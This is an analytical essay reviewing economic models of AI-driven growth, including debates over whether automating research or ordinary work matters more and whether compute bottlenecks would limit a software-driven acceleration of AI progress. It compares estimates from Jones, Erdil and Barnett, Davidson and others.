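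The full model adds a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Research uses the same mix of automated and human tasks as the rest of the economy, so we can't use the model to tell whether automating research or ordinary work matters more. Even with both included, growth accelerates very slowly when automation continues at its historical pace. In the January 2026 version by Jones and Tonetti, output per person is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

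They warned that these numbers would change. The March version by Jones and Tonetti lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 and reduced the gain in 2060 to 13 per cent. It also added a scenario in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In that scenario, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, not a forecast. In slides for a talk in May, Jones updated the gain in 2060 to 15 per cent and growth in 2040 in the fast scenario to 13 per cent.

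### Why the models disagree

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links, but the speed of automation seems to matter more. Jones and Tonetti's fast and slow scenarios have the same elasticity and differ mainly in how quickly machines improve. Changing the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the 2060 gain only from 19 to 13 per cent.

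*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, sets the elasticity at 0.5 and assumes no rapid advances in robotics. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and is growing by 15 per cent a year. Faster research contributes little, raising labour productivity by less than 1 per cent by 2030, though Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. So weak links are compatible with very fast growth, at least for a few years, if AI takes over enough work quickly. Korinek and colleagues don't claim that it will, and they attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

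The two approaches imply very different speeds. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation, as Davidson guessed, and effective compute grows fivefold a year, moving from 20 per cent to full automation takes about six years. If machines instead take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the share of tasks that people do falls from 19 per cent in 2023 to about 14 per cent in 2040.

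There is little direct evidence for either pace. Past automation mostly required a separate invention for each task, such as the combine harvester for harvesting grain. A general AI system that learns many tasks at once could break this pattern, so extrapolating from past automation may be too cautious. But estimates of how computing power relates to the share of tasks automated are largely guesswork, especially for physical work.

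Robots are therefore a large part of the disagreement. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts that robots will match typical human workers at general physical labour by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. It argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is true of the elasticity between human and machine tasks, but if energy became the scarce input, growth would depend on how well other inputs could substitute for it.

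The models also differ on investment, though less than on the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti hold investment in capital at 20 per cent of output, and research spending at a fixed share too. In GATE, people invest more when they expect AI to raise returns, which buys more computing and brings the next round of automation forward. A fixed saving rate leaves out much of that response. The slow forecast in the January version is sensitive to research, since adding a one-time 25 per cent increase in research productivity raised the gain in output per person after 20 years from 4 to 22 per cent.

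## March 2025: the argument that research is a small part of growth

In their March 2025 essay, Erdil and Barnett accepted that an AI able to do all research, and used only for that, would probably raise annual economic growth by at least a few percentage points. But the same system could do most other jobs too, and they expected those jobs to yield more value and more growth than research, both before and after AI surpassed people at every task.

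They also argued that a shortage of computing power would hold back automated AI research, and that AI would take over many ordinary jobs before it could do everything a researcher does. The essay starts from an estimate of how much research has contributed to growth so far and closes with advice for companies and governments.

### The calculation

Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Capital deepening accounted for about half of this, and TFP growth for 0.8 percentage points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 of those 0.8 percentage points to research funded by private firms.

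Public research makes up only about a quarter of American R&D spending, but it needs a separate estimate because a dollar of it may benefit other people more than a dollar of private research does. Erdil and Barnett took their figure from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which attributed about a quarter of TFP growth to public research. That adds another 0.2 of a point, bringing the contribution of all research to 0.4 of a point. This is half of TFP growth but only about 20 per cent of the growth in output per hour. Erdil and Barnett attribute the rest of TFP growth to better management, learning by doing, the spread of existing knowledge and similar causes.

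They checked this against US investment, which they put at about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D. That five-to-one ratio matches the contributions to growth in output per hour, of which capital deepening accounts for 50 per cent and private R&D for 10 per cent.

Finally, Erdil and Barnett compared the effects of labour and R&D on output. One per cent more labour raises American output by about 0.6 per cent, which they thought was probably about five times the effect of one per cent more R&D. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. They concluded that anyone who wants to create the most value should "automate whatever is being paid the most money in the current economy". The resulting economy would be much larger and could reinvest its output, and growth might eventually reach ten times today's rate, with formal research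 playing a minor part.

### Checking the figures

The official numbers are close to the essay's. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2023 release, output per hour outside farming grew 1.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 2022. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in the workforce 0.3 and TFP 0.7 (or 0.8 if farms are included). The bureau's March 2026 release revises TFP growth to 0.9 for 1987 to 2024 and leaves research's share of it at 0.2.

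However, the 0.2 covers only spillovers to other firms, since what firms earn on their own research appears under capital. In *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics tells users to add the two to get the total effect. The yearly index in its *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* data implies that the part under capital contributed about 0.12 of a point a year up to 2022. Adding it raises the contribution of all research from 0.4 to about 0.5 of a point, or from 21 to 26 per cent of growth in output per hour.

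The spillover figure also depends on an assumed rate of return. In *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018), the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes how it makes the same calculation for the whole economy. It estimates the stock of research by adding up past spending and subtracting an allowance for ageing, then assumes that each extra dollar in the private stock yields 30 cents of output a year. In 2016 the private stock grew by about $55 billion. Thirty per cent of that is $16 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of American output, so the Bureau recorded a contribution of about 0.1 of a percentage point. If the true return were 60 per cent, the contribution would be twice as large. Thirty per cent isn't obviously too low, though. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite an estimate of 55 per cent for private research, but that includes the earnings of the firm that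 paid for it.

For public research, the Bureau assumes a return of only 10 per cent, which gives a contribution of 0.05 of a point. Fieldhouse and Mertens arrived at a figure four times as high, and theirs deserves more weight because they tried to measure the effect. They reviewed every major change Congress had made to the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War, and selected those that were largely unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy. When such a change raised the government's stock of R&D by 1 per cent, business TFP eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent, with the clearest effects 8 to 15 years later. Some of that gain came from roads, schools and other infrastructure that state and local governments built at the same time. Fieldhouse and Mertens removed this part before estimating research's own contribution.

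The one-quarter figure that Erdil and Barnett used appears in *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business Sector TFP* (2023), a summary by the think tank ITIF of the first draft of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper. In the December 2025 version, Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered the figure to one-fifth for the whole postwar period. The change hardly affects the argument, because the contribution was still 0.19 percentage points a year both from 1990 to 2009 and from 2010 to 2021.

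Comin (2004) also found that research makes a small contribution, well before Erdil and Barnett did. In *R&D: A Small Contribution to Productivity Growth*, he inferred the contribution from how much firms chose to spend on research, and concluded that it added less than 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

### What the spending comparison can show

The essay's spending figures need correcting. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the federal research statistics agency NCSES, estimates that R&D spending reached $993 billion in 2024, but this includes research that governments and universities paid for. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series puts private R&D that year at $796 billion and counts it as part of private investment. If the essay's $5 trillion is total private investment, subtracting R&D leaves about $4.2 trillion.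 The ratio of other investment to R&D is still about five to one, because both figures fall by a similar proportion.

A deeper problem is that the comparison matches spending to the wrong benefit. The 0.2 of a point consists of gains to other firms, which a company has no reason to count when deciding how much to spend on research. The relevant number is the 0.12 that goes to the firms that pay for it. Other capital contributed about 0.8, or between six and seven times as much. That ratio is close enough to the spending ratio to suggest that firms invest roughly in line with what they earn back, but we can learn little from it about what research is worth to everyone else.

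Other evidence suggests that research is worth a lot. The 2023 draft of *The Returns to Government R&D* put the return on public research outside defence at 150 to 300 per cent a year, and the later version narrowed this to between 140 and 210 per cent. Fieldhouse and Mertens combine their result with an estimate of 67 per cent for all American R&D to calculate a return of about 56 per cent on private R&D. Ordinary capital earns about 7 per cent. Research capital depreciates faster, at about 16 per cent a year, but its return is still much higher after subtracting that.

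Research can have high returns and still contribute little to growth if a country spends little on it. Erdil and Barnett considered whether spillovers explain why research spending is so low. They answered that this could hardly make research responsible for most TFP growth, since TFP varies between countries and periods for many other reasons. This seems a reasonable reply to the claim that research explains nearly all past growth, but it doesn't show where the next dollar, or the next AI worker, would do the most good.

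### Who gets the credit for capital deepening

The largest item in the accounting is capital deepening, and the 20 per cent figure depends on treating it as separate from research. If research raises output by 1 per cent, people also buy more capital, as with the mill owner's looms, and in the long run capital tends to grow about as fast as output. With an elasticity of 0.4 for capital (what remains after labour's 0.6), the first 1 per cent of output leads to enough new capital for another 0.4 per cent, which leads to another 0.16 per cent, and so on. The total increase in output is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67 per cent.

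This correction raises the essay's own estimate of research's contribution from 0.4 to 0.67 of a percentage point, or 35 per cent of growth in output per hour. Applying it to all TFP growth gives 70 per cent. The table combines this correction with the earlier one.

| What counts | Points of growth a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett's estimate | 0.4 | 21% |
| The same, with what firms earn on their own research | 0.5 | 26% |
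| Erdil and Barnett's estimate, with the capital that follows | 0.67 | 35% |
| Both corrections | 0.83 | 44% |
| Jones's "ideas" (growth per person, not per hour) | 1.0 | 50% |
| All TFP growth, with the capital that follows | 1.33 | 70% |

Crediting research with all the capital that follows overstates its role. Between 1987 and 2025, the Bureau's measure of capital grew 3.4 per cent a year while output grew 2.9 per cent, so some of the growth in capital had other causes. But computers grew fastest, at about 14 per cent a year, and people bought so many largely because chip research had made them cheap.

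The 50 per cent in the table is the share of growth that the other causes don't explain, all of which is attributed to ideas. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) divides this into 0.7 of a point from a rise in the share of people and money devoted to research, and 0.3 from population growth, which also supplies researchers. Erdil and Barnett object to this kind of method because some of the gains it attributes to research may have come from better management or practice on the job. The objection is fair, but their own method understates research's contribution by leaving out research whose effects can't be traced in the statistics.

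Foreign research is an important example, because the 0.4 of a point covers only research that Americans paid for, and the gains from foreign ideas end up under "everything else". As Jones points out, nobody thinks Luxembourg or Singapore grows only because of its own researchers' ideas. The United States relies less on foreign ideas, but its chip makers use Dutch machines and its hospitals use German vaccines. For a forecast about AI, the contribution of research worldwide is the more useful number.

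The shares also don't show how much growth would have occurred without research. A technique has to be invented before it can spread or workers can get faster at using it. Much of this growth required both research and diffusion, so stopping either one might have prevented most of it, and any division of the credit between them depends partly on accounting choices.

### Ten times the workers or ten times the researchers

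Elasticities are more useful for forecasting because they describe what happens when the amount of research changes. Erdil and Barnett's elasticity for research is 0.12, a fifth of 0.6. This is about right on a narrow count. The American stock of private R&D grew 4.7 per cent a year from 1987 to 2024 and contributed 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, which implies an elasticity of 0.11.

Broader estimates of the elasticity are higher. Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth steady. Their β of 3.4 for the whole economy implies an elasticity of 1 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.3. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) divided 1.61 per cent annual growth in ideas by 4.2 per cent growth in research and got 0.38. Both calculations rely on the assumption that all growth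 in ideas or TFP comes from research, which Erdil and Barnett call unsupported. They point out that even 0.3 is only half the elasticity of labour.

With ten times as much labour and the same capital, output would be 10^0.6, or 4.0, times as large. With ten times as much research, it would eventually be 1.3 times as large at an elasticity of 0.12, 2.0 times at 0.3 and 2.4 times at 0.38. If capital caught up, output would be ten times as large with ten times the labour, and about 1.6 times as large with ten times the research at the lowest elasticity. Correcting for capital deepening therefore makes research look more important in the history of growth, but it doesn't close the gap between the elasticities of output with respect to labour and research.

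But multiplying all labour by ten takes far more AI workers than multiplying research by ten. The essay treats the 20-to-1 difference in spending as another reason to automate ordinary work, but when AI workers are limited, that difference is a reason to start with research. Suppose a country has 1,000 ordinary workers and 50 researchers, all on the same pay, and must put all its new AI workers into one group or the other. The table shows how many times larger output would become, with capital held fixed.

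| AI workers added | All in ordinary work | All in research, elasticity 0.12 | All in research, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| 450 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| 9,000 | 3.98 | 1.87 | 4.76 |

The first 50 AI workers would double the amount of research if assigned to it, but would add only 5 per cent to ordinary labour if assigned there instead. Even at the low elasticity, research is the better use of AI workers until they number about 70 per cent of the human workforce. At an elasticity of 0.3, it remains better until they outnumber human workers by about 17 to 1.

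In this example, a country would do best to use AI workers for both research and ordinary jobs. Output is highest when about a sixth of all workers, human and AI, do research, or about a third at the higher elasticity. Fewer than 5 per cent do research at the start, so the first AI workers would be more useful there, but most would end up in ordinary jobs, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

The example leaves out several things that count against research. The gains from public research took a decade or so to appear, while an AI bookkeeper is useful at once. The elasticities also cover all research inputs, including microscopes and test sites, so adding researchers alone would achieve less. And the example shows what would be best for the country, but companies will decide where most AI systems work. Much of the benefit of research goes to others, so companies have good reason to sell AI for ordinary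 work even where research would do more good. The essay is therefore more convincing as a forecast of where AI companies will earn money than as a claim about the best use of AI. An AI laboratory's research on its own models is a partial exception, because the laboratory can sell the results.

### A higher level or faster growth

A one-time expansion of either kind does not permanently raise growth. Suppose the number of researchers rose tenfold overnight and then stayed in proportion to the population. In Jones's equation, with no duplicated work, a β of 3 and initial TFP growth of 1 per cent a year, TFP growth would jump to 10 per cent. It would then slow because each advance makes the next one harder. By Jones's formula for this decline, TFP growth would fall halfway back to 1 per cent in about three years. The level of TFP would end up a little more than twice what it would otherwise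 have been.

The speed of the decline depends heavily on how fast ideas get harder to find. Jones works out a milder case in which TFP growth starts at 2 per cent and falls back towards 1 per cent. Half of that fall takes 14 years with the economy-wide β of 3, but about two centuries with the chip industry's β of 0.2. When β is that low, a one-off increase in research can look like permanently faster growth over any forecast period.

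AI workers probably won't arrive all at once, however. If they expand both ordinary labour and research by 20 per cent a year, ordinary labour adds about 12 percentage points to annual growth. Research adds about 2 points at an elasticity of 0.12 and about 6 at 0.3. This is the best case for the deployment-first side on growth, because both workforces expand at the same rate, so the one with the higher elasticity adds more. Research would contribute more only if it expanded much faster than ordinary labour, or if it kept making AI workers cheaper and better.

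### Whether the past is a guide

A cause that changed slowly can explain little of past growth and still have a large effect when it changes quickly. If farmers used almost the same amount of fertiliser every year for half a century, fertiliser would explain almost none of the rise in harvests, but doubling it could still raise them. Research effort rose by only a few per cent a year over the past century, whereas laboratories that could copy AI researchers might increase it a thousandfold within a few years. The 20 per cent share is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of that increase, and the elasticities are a better one.

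Even the elasticities come from an economy in which people did the research and it expanded slowly. One critic of the essay argued that many delays in research come from the limits of people, who can keep only a few things in mind at once, manage a few hours of hard thinking a day, and take nearly three decades to become scientists. Past automation gave researchers better tools without removing these limits. If AI researchers don't have the same limits, the historical elasticity could be too low.

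It could also be too high. A thousand times as many researchers would probably duplicate more of one another's work, and they would have to share the existing telescopes and clinical trials until there were more. Erdil and Barnett note that scientists have already automated much of the programming in their work without an explosion of discoveries. This is some evidence for bottlenecks, although it concerns automating only parts of the job.

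The average also covers fields with very different returns to research. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for chips and, on one measure, 7.2 for corn. Ten times as much corn research would eventually make yields only about 1.4 times as high as they would otherwise be, while chip research has historically brought far larger gains for the same proportional increase in effort. People directing AI researchers could depart from today's mix of projects and concentrate on the fields with the best returns, though the benefit to the whole economy would still depend on how much people need what those fields produce.

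### Cures, weapons and the meaning of progress

Other critics objected to using economic growth as the measure. They argued that a cure for cancer or ageing would matter to people far more than its effect on GDP suggests, and that cutting carbon emissions might do little for productivity in the short run but prevent great damage later. The official statistics support this objection. The Bureau assumes a low return on public research partly because some of it "does not appear in measures of growth", and cites as an example the work of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

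Barnett replied that the essay's claim was about output, meaning that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. The elasticities for equal proportional increases support that claim. But the essay also denied that research would be the most *socially* valuable use of AI, and a comparison of GDP can't establish that.

Barnett's other, more direct reply to the objection is that technological progress needs much more than formal research, so valuing R&D below broad automation does not mean valuing progress below other things. People have to build the infrastructure and tools that experiments require, and then make and distribute whatever the experiments produce. Billions of people could benefit from the design of the Covid-19 vaccine, as Jones notes, but factories also had to make the doses, and nurses had to inject them. An AI that did this work would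 have saved lives without discovering anything. Erdil and Barnett therefore expected even medical progress to speed up mainly through automating work outside R&D.

This is a good reason not to assume that a cure needs only an AI scientist. It doesn't show that the other work matters more, since factories and nurses couldn't have vaccinated anyone against Covid-19 without a vaccine design. It also makes the dispute depend more on definitions, because Barnett counts a robot that builds a laboratory as broad automation even though its only purpose is research.

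Another objection was that governments care about power as well as growth. AI that did research only on chips, cyberattacks and weapons might add less to GDP than AI that worked throughout the economy, but more to a country's strength. Competition between countries could push governments to automate that research first. Past budgets make this plausible. Defence has accounted for about a quarter of American R&D spending on average since the war, yet Fieldhouse and Mertens could not find a reliable effect of defence research on business productivity, and they assume in their accounting that it contributed nothing to growth.

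Broad automation also brings power, because a country with automated mines, shipyards and factories can build more ships and drones than its rivals. The strategic argument for research is therefore strongest where one discovery, such as a way to break an enemy's codes, might outweigh a large advantage in production. In a war of attrition between countries with similar weapons, production capacity could matter more than new discoveries.

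## 2025: whether software research can accelerate on a fixed stock of computers

AI research may run ahead of the rest of the economy, partly because software can change much faster than factories. A laboratory can adopt a better training method within weeks, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. If AI researchers could keep speeding up their own work through better software alone, AI might become far more capable before most firms had found much use for it.

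If each round of improvement also needs more chips, AI progress depends on the economic feedback loop to pay for them. AI could speed up chip production too, but Erdil and Barnett point out that this would require deploying it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply it. Broad deployment would then determine how fast AI progresses.

The two sides are therefore arguing about a thought experiment, which holds the stock of computers fixed to isolate what the software feedback loop could do by itself. The actual stock is growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026).

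### When research effort is the only input

When AI systems do the research, Jones's equation gives accelerating progress if λ, which allows for duplicated work, is larger than β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. For AI software, progress means higher efficiency, or more useful work from the same computers. It is convenient to combine λ and β into one number, the returns to research:

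r = λ ÷ β

The loop accelerates by itself if r is above 1. Each doubling of research effort eventually produces r doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. One doubling of effort therefore leads to two doublings of AI researchers if r is 2, but only half a doubling if r is 0.5.

The table shows how long the loop would take to improve software 32-fold and about 1,000-fold if the first doubling takes six months, which is close to the recent pace, and no work is duplicated (λ = 1).

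| Returns to research, r | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5 years | 512 years |
| 0.825 | 3.4 years | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.44 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

Values of r just above and just below 1 give similar results for the first few doublings, and the gap widens later. So if r were slightly below 1, acceleration would not sustain itself, but progress could still be fast for several years. The speed also depends on λ and β separately. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84 per cent as long as the one before, compared with 71 per cent in the table.

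With r at 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months, so it must stop applying before then. One reason, given in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), is that each round of improvement takes time, because somebody has to train and test the new system before it can start work on the next. Ord calls this the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, growth can still be faster than exponential, but efficiency stays finite.

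### Estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*, including SAT solvers and linear programming software. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

| Software | Period | Growth in efficiency | Estimate of r | 90% range |
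|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

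(The chess range follows from the standard error of 0.15.)

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but the range for SAT solvers is the only one entirely above 1, and the basis for that estimate is flimsy. Erdil and colleagues took it from a sentence in another paper's abstract, according to which better algorithms had improved SAT solving at least as much as better hardware had. They combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

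Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests that developers ran. For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate and a count of the people publishing papers on the subject. Estimates based on average growth rates can be far off. For chess, dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in testing gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full data. The other four fields lack the data for this comparison, and their central estimates are all at or somewhat below the result of simple division.

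Erdil and colleagues also warn that a count of researchers leaves out the computing power used for experiments. This matters a great deal in computer vision, because researchers moved to much larger neural networks during the period studied. If some of the progress came from larger experiments, the table overstates r by attributing that progress to researchers. But software research improves more than efficiency. Ord describes models of this kind as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, and would presumably do so whenever that would help more.

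Erdil and Barnett concluded that self-sustaining acceleration would be "about as likely as not" if research effort were the only input. In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson judged acceleration more likely. They began with the same condition and the same kind of evidence, then allowed for compute by assuming an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between compute and researchers. Davidson thought it more likely than not that software could still accelerate by itself. The two sides are thus fairly close on r and disagree mostly about compute.

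### The ceiling on research output

An AI researcher has to test promising ideas, usually by training models, which takes computing power. If researchers are a poor substitute for computing power, a laboratory with many more AI researchers and the same computers will soon have a long queue of untested ideas.

The standard formula for combining two equally important inputs is:

research output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

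K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and ρ equals (σ − 1) ÷ σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. K and L both start at 1, and L then grows without limit while K stays fixed. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ approaches zero, leaving (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Erdil and Barnett used a σ of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The exponent is then 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, and the ceiling is 5.0, so unlimited AI researchers would raise research output only about fivefold. The table shows how quickly the ceiling rises as σ approaches 1.

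| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5.0 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 14 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 88 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times | no limit |

The elasticity hardly matters for a tenfold increase in researchers but matters enormously for a millionfold increase. Nobody can measure it precisely enough to tell 0.8 from 0.9 in a laboratory that has never had an increase that large.

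The ceiling limits how fast the software improves, but not how good it can eventually become. A laboratory at the fivefold ceiling would improve its software up to five times as fast as before, then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

Including compute as an input also makes the condition for acceleration stricter. At the start, with both inputs equally important, 1 per cent more researchers gives only 0.5 per cent more research output, so r has to exceed 2. As AI researchers multiply, each further 1 per cent adds less, so the required r rises. Even with r at 3.54, the highest figure in the earlier table, acceleration at a σ of 0.7 would end once efficiency had risen about ninefold. Erdil and Barnett said that a software-only intelligence explosion would fizzle out within a tenfold gain. They did not show their working, but the calculation for a σ of 0.7 supports them. With a σ of 0.9,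 the same r would allow acceleration to continue until efficiency had risen about 4,400-fold.

If σ is 1, the ceiling disappears and the required r stays at 2, or somewhat higher if compute matters more than labour. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would put labour's weight at 0.41 and the required r at 2.4. Only the SAT solver estimate is that high. Eth and Davidson's conclusion therefore requires either returns well above most of these estimates or experiments that need less compute as software improves.

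### Evidence from four laboratories

Two economists, Whitfill and Wu (2025), tried to measure σ for AI research directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Because two of the four companies are young, the data contain only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

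They inferred the elasticity from how the laboratories spent their money. If computing gets cheaper while wages stay the same, a laboratory that can easily use computing in place of people will buy so much more computing that its share of the budget grows. A laboratory that needs the two in fixed proportions will buy little extra computing, and the share going to salaries will grow.

Whitfill and Wu applied this method in two ways. In the first, the inputs were researchers and raw computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and research compute per employee rose so much that spending shifted towards computing. They estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that each 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in compute per employee. With σ above 1, compute would not be a bottleneck, and r would only have to exceed 1.

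In the second version, the inputs were researchers and "near-frontier" experiments, whose size keeps pace with the largest models. Those models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive. The laboratories kept paying for them anyway, as if there were no substitute. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

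Both versions describe the same spending, but they give opposite answers because the price of computing fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. The growing budget for computing therefore looks like a response to falling prices in the version that uses the first price, and like a necessity in the version that uses the second.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute in every firm and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which leaves little for relative prices to explain and probably pushes the estimate towards zero.

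Other inputs were also rough. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. One critic calculated that the method implied about $30 million of research computing at OpenAI for 2023 and 2024 together, but the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. An error of the same proportion every year would not affect the estimates, but nobody knows whether the proportion was constant.

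In an online discussion of the results, another critic pointed out that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the effective price of experimental computing had fallen faster than the price of chips. In response, Whitfill re-estimated the first version, assuming that algorithmic efficiency had doubled every eight months. This kind of correction moves a σ above 1 closer to 1, but not below it. For example, if the price of computing relative to wages had halved every two years, an estimate of 2.58 would fall to about 1.4. The second version doesn't change, because better algorithms make both the experiments and the frontier models more efficient, and these effects cancel out.

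The re-estimate is weaker evidence than the original because it uses the same 27 observations and adds a smooth trend that Whitfill assumed for all four firms. When the pair first published their results, they leaned towards the second version and thought compute could be a major bottleneck, but said the data should not change anyone's mind by much, which seems right to me. Their work is more useful for showing that the answer depends on what counts as an experiment.

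### Whether experiments get cheaper too

Davidson had already addressed that question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note for the think tank Forethought. He argued that research needs experiments, but that a fixed stock of computers can run more of them as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half the computation, so it can run twice as many experiments on such models.

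If this is correct, the ceiling no longer holds. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of both AI researchers and experiments, and doubling both inputs doubles research output whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1.

One objection is that experiments on past models may not be informative about future ones, since many methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one. If useful experiments have to be near the frontier, and frontier models grow along with efficiency, a fixed stock of computers can run only a fixed number of useful experiments. Davidson replied that over the previous decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress did not slow. A laboratory could also stop enlarging its models for a while and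 use its efficiency gains to run more experiments.

This reply seems strong against the claim that only near-frontier experiments count, but it is weaker against the broader claim that compute matters, because total experimental compute was growing rapidly throughout that decade. It also assumes that the compute needed to run an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Some improvements, such as compressing a finished model so that it runs on fewer chips, reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for training. When σ is below 1, the slower-growing input determines the pace of progress, so self-sustaining acceleration would require high enough returns in both kinds of efficiency.

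### Whether factories are a good guide

Davidson's other main reply was that an elasticity estimated in manufacturing is little guide to AI research. Most such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Using them to predict the effect of a millionfold rise means applying a formula far outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

They also tend to measure the short run. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well until somebody redesigns the production line, and studies over longer periods find higher elasticities. Jones has suggested this is because firms eventually invent methods suited to whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thought fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work within days or weeks, but better methods may need testing, which would take computing time.

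The manufacturing figures also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times faster. That exceeds the fivefold ceiling for unlimited ordinary researchers, so either the guesses are too high or the ceiling is too low.

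Better researchers could get more from the same computers by running smaller experiments and extrapolating from them, stopping unpromising ones early, choosing better ideas to test and removing waste from every layer of the software. They could also work on improvements that need little computing, such as the programs that give a finished model its tools and instructions. Davidson argued that only one of these routes has to work, and therefore considered a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times fairly implausible. Davidson thought σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which puts the maximum speed-up at 32 times or higher.

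That argument partly assumes its conclusion, since it derives the elasticity from a judgement about how fast research could go. But AI researchers gave that judgement some support when Forethought interviewed them for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but still thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Only the lower end of that range fits easily with a σ of 0.7.

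### The case that compute drives progress

Erdil and Barnett's main evidence from AI itself is that experimental compute and software efficiency were both growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in any other software field they had examined. If researchers' ideas were all that mattered, there would be no particular reason for the two rates to match.

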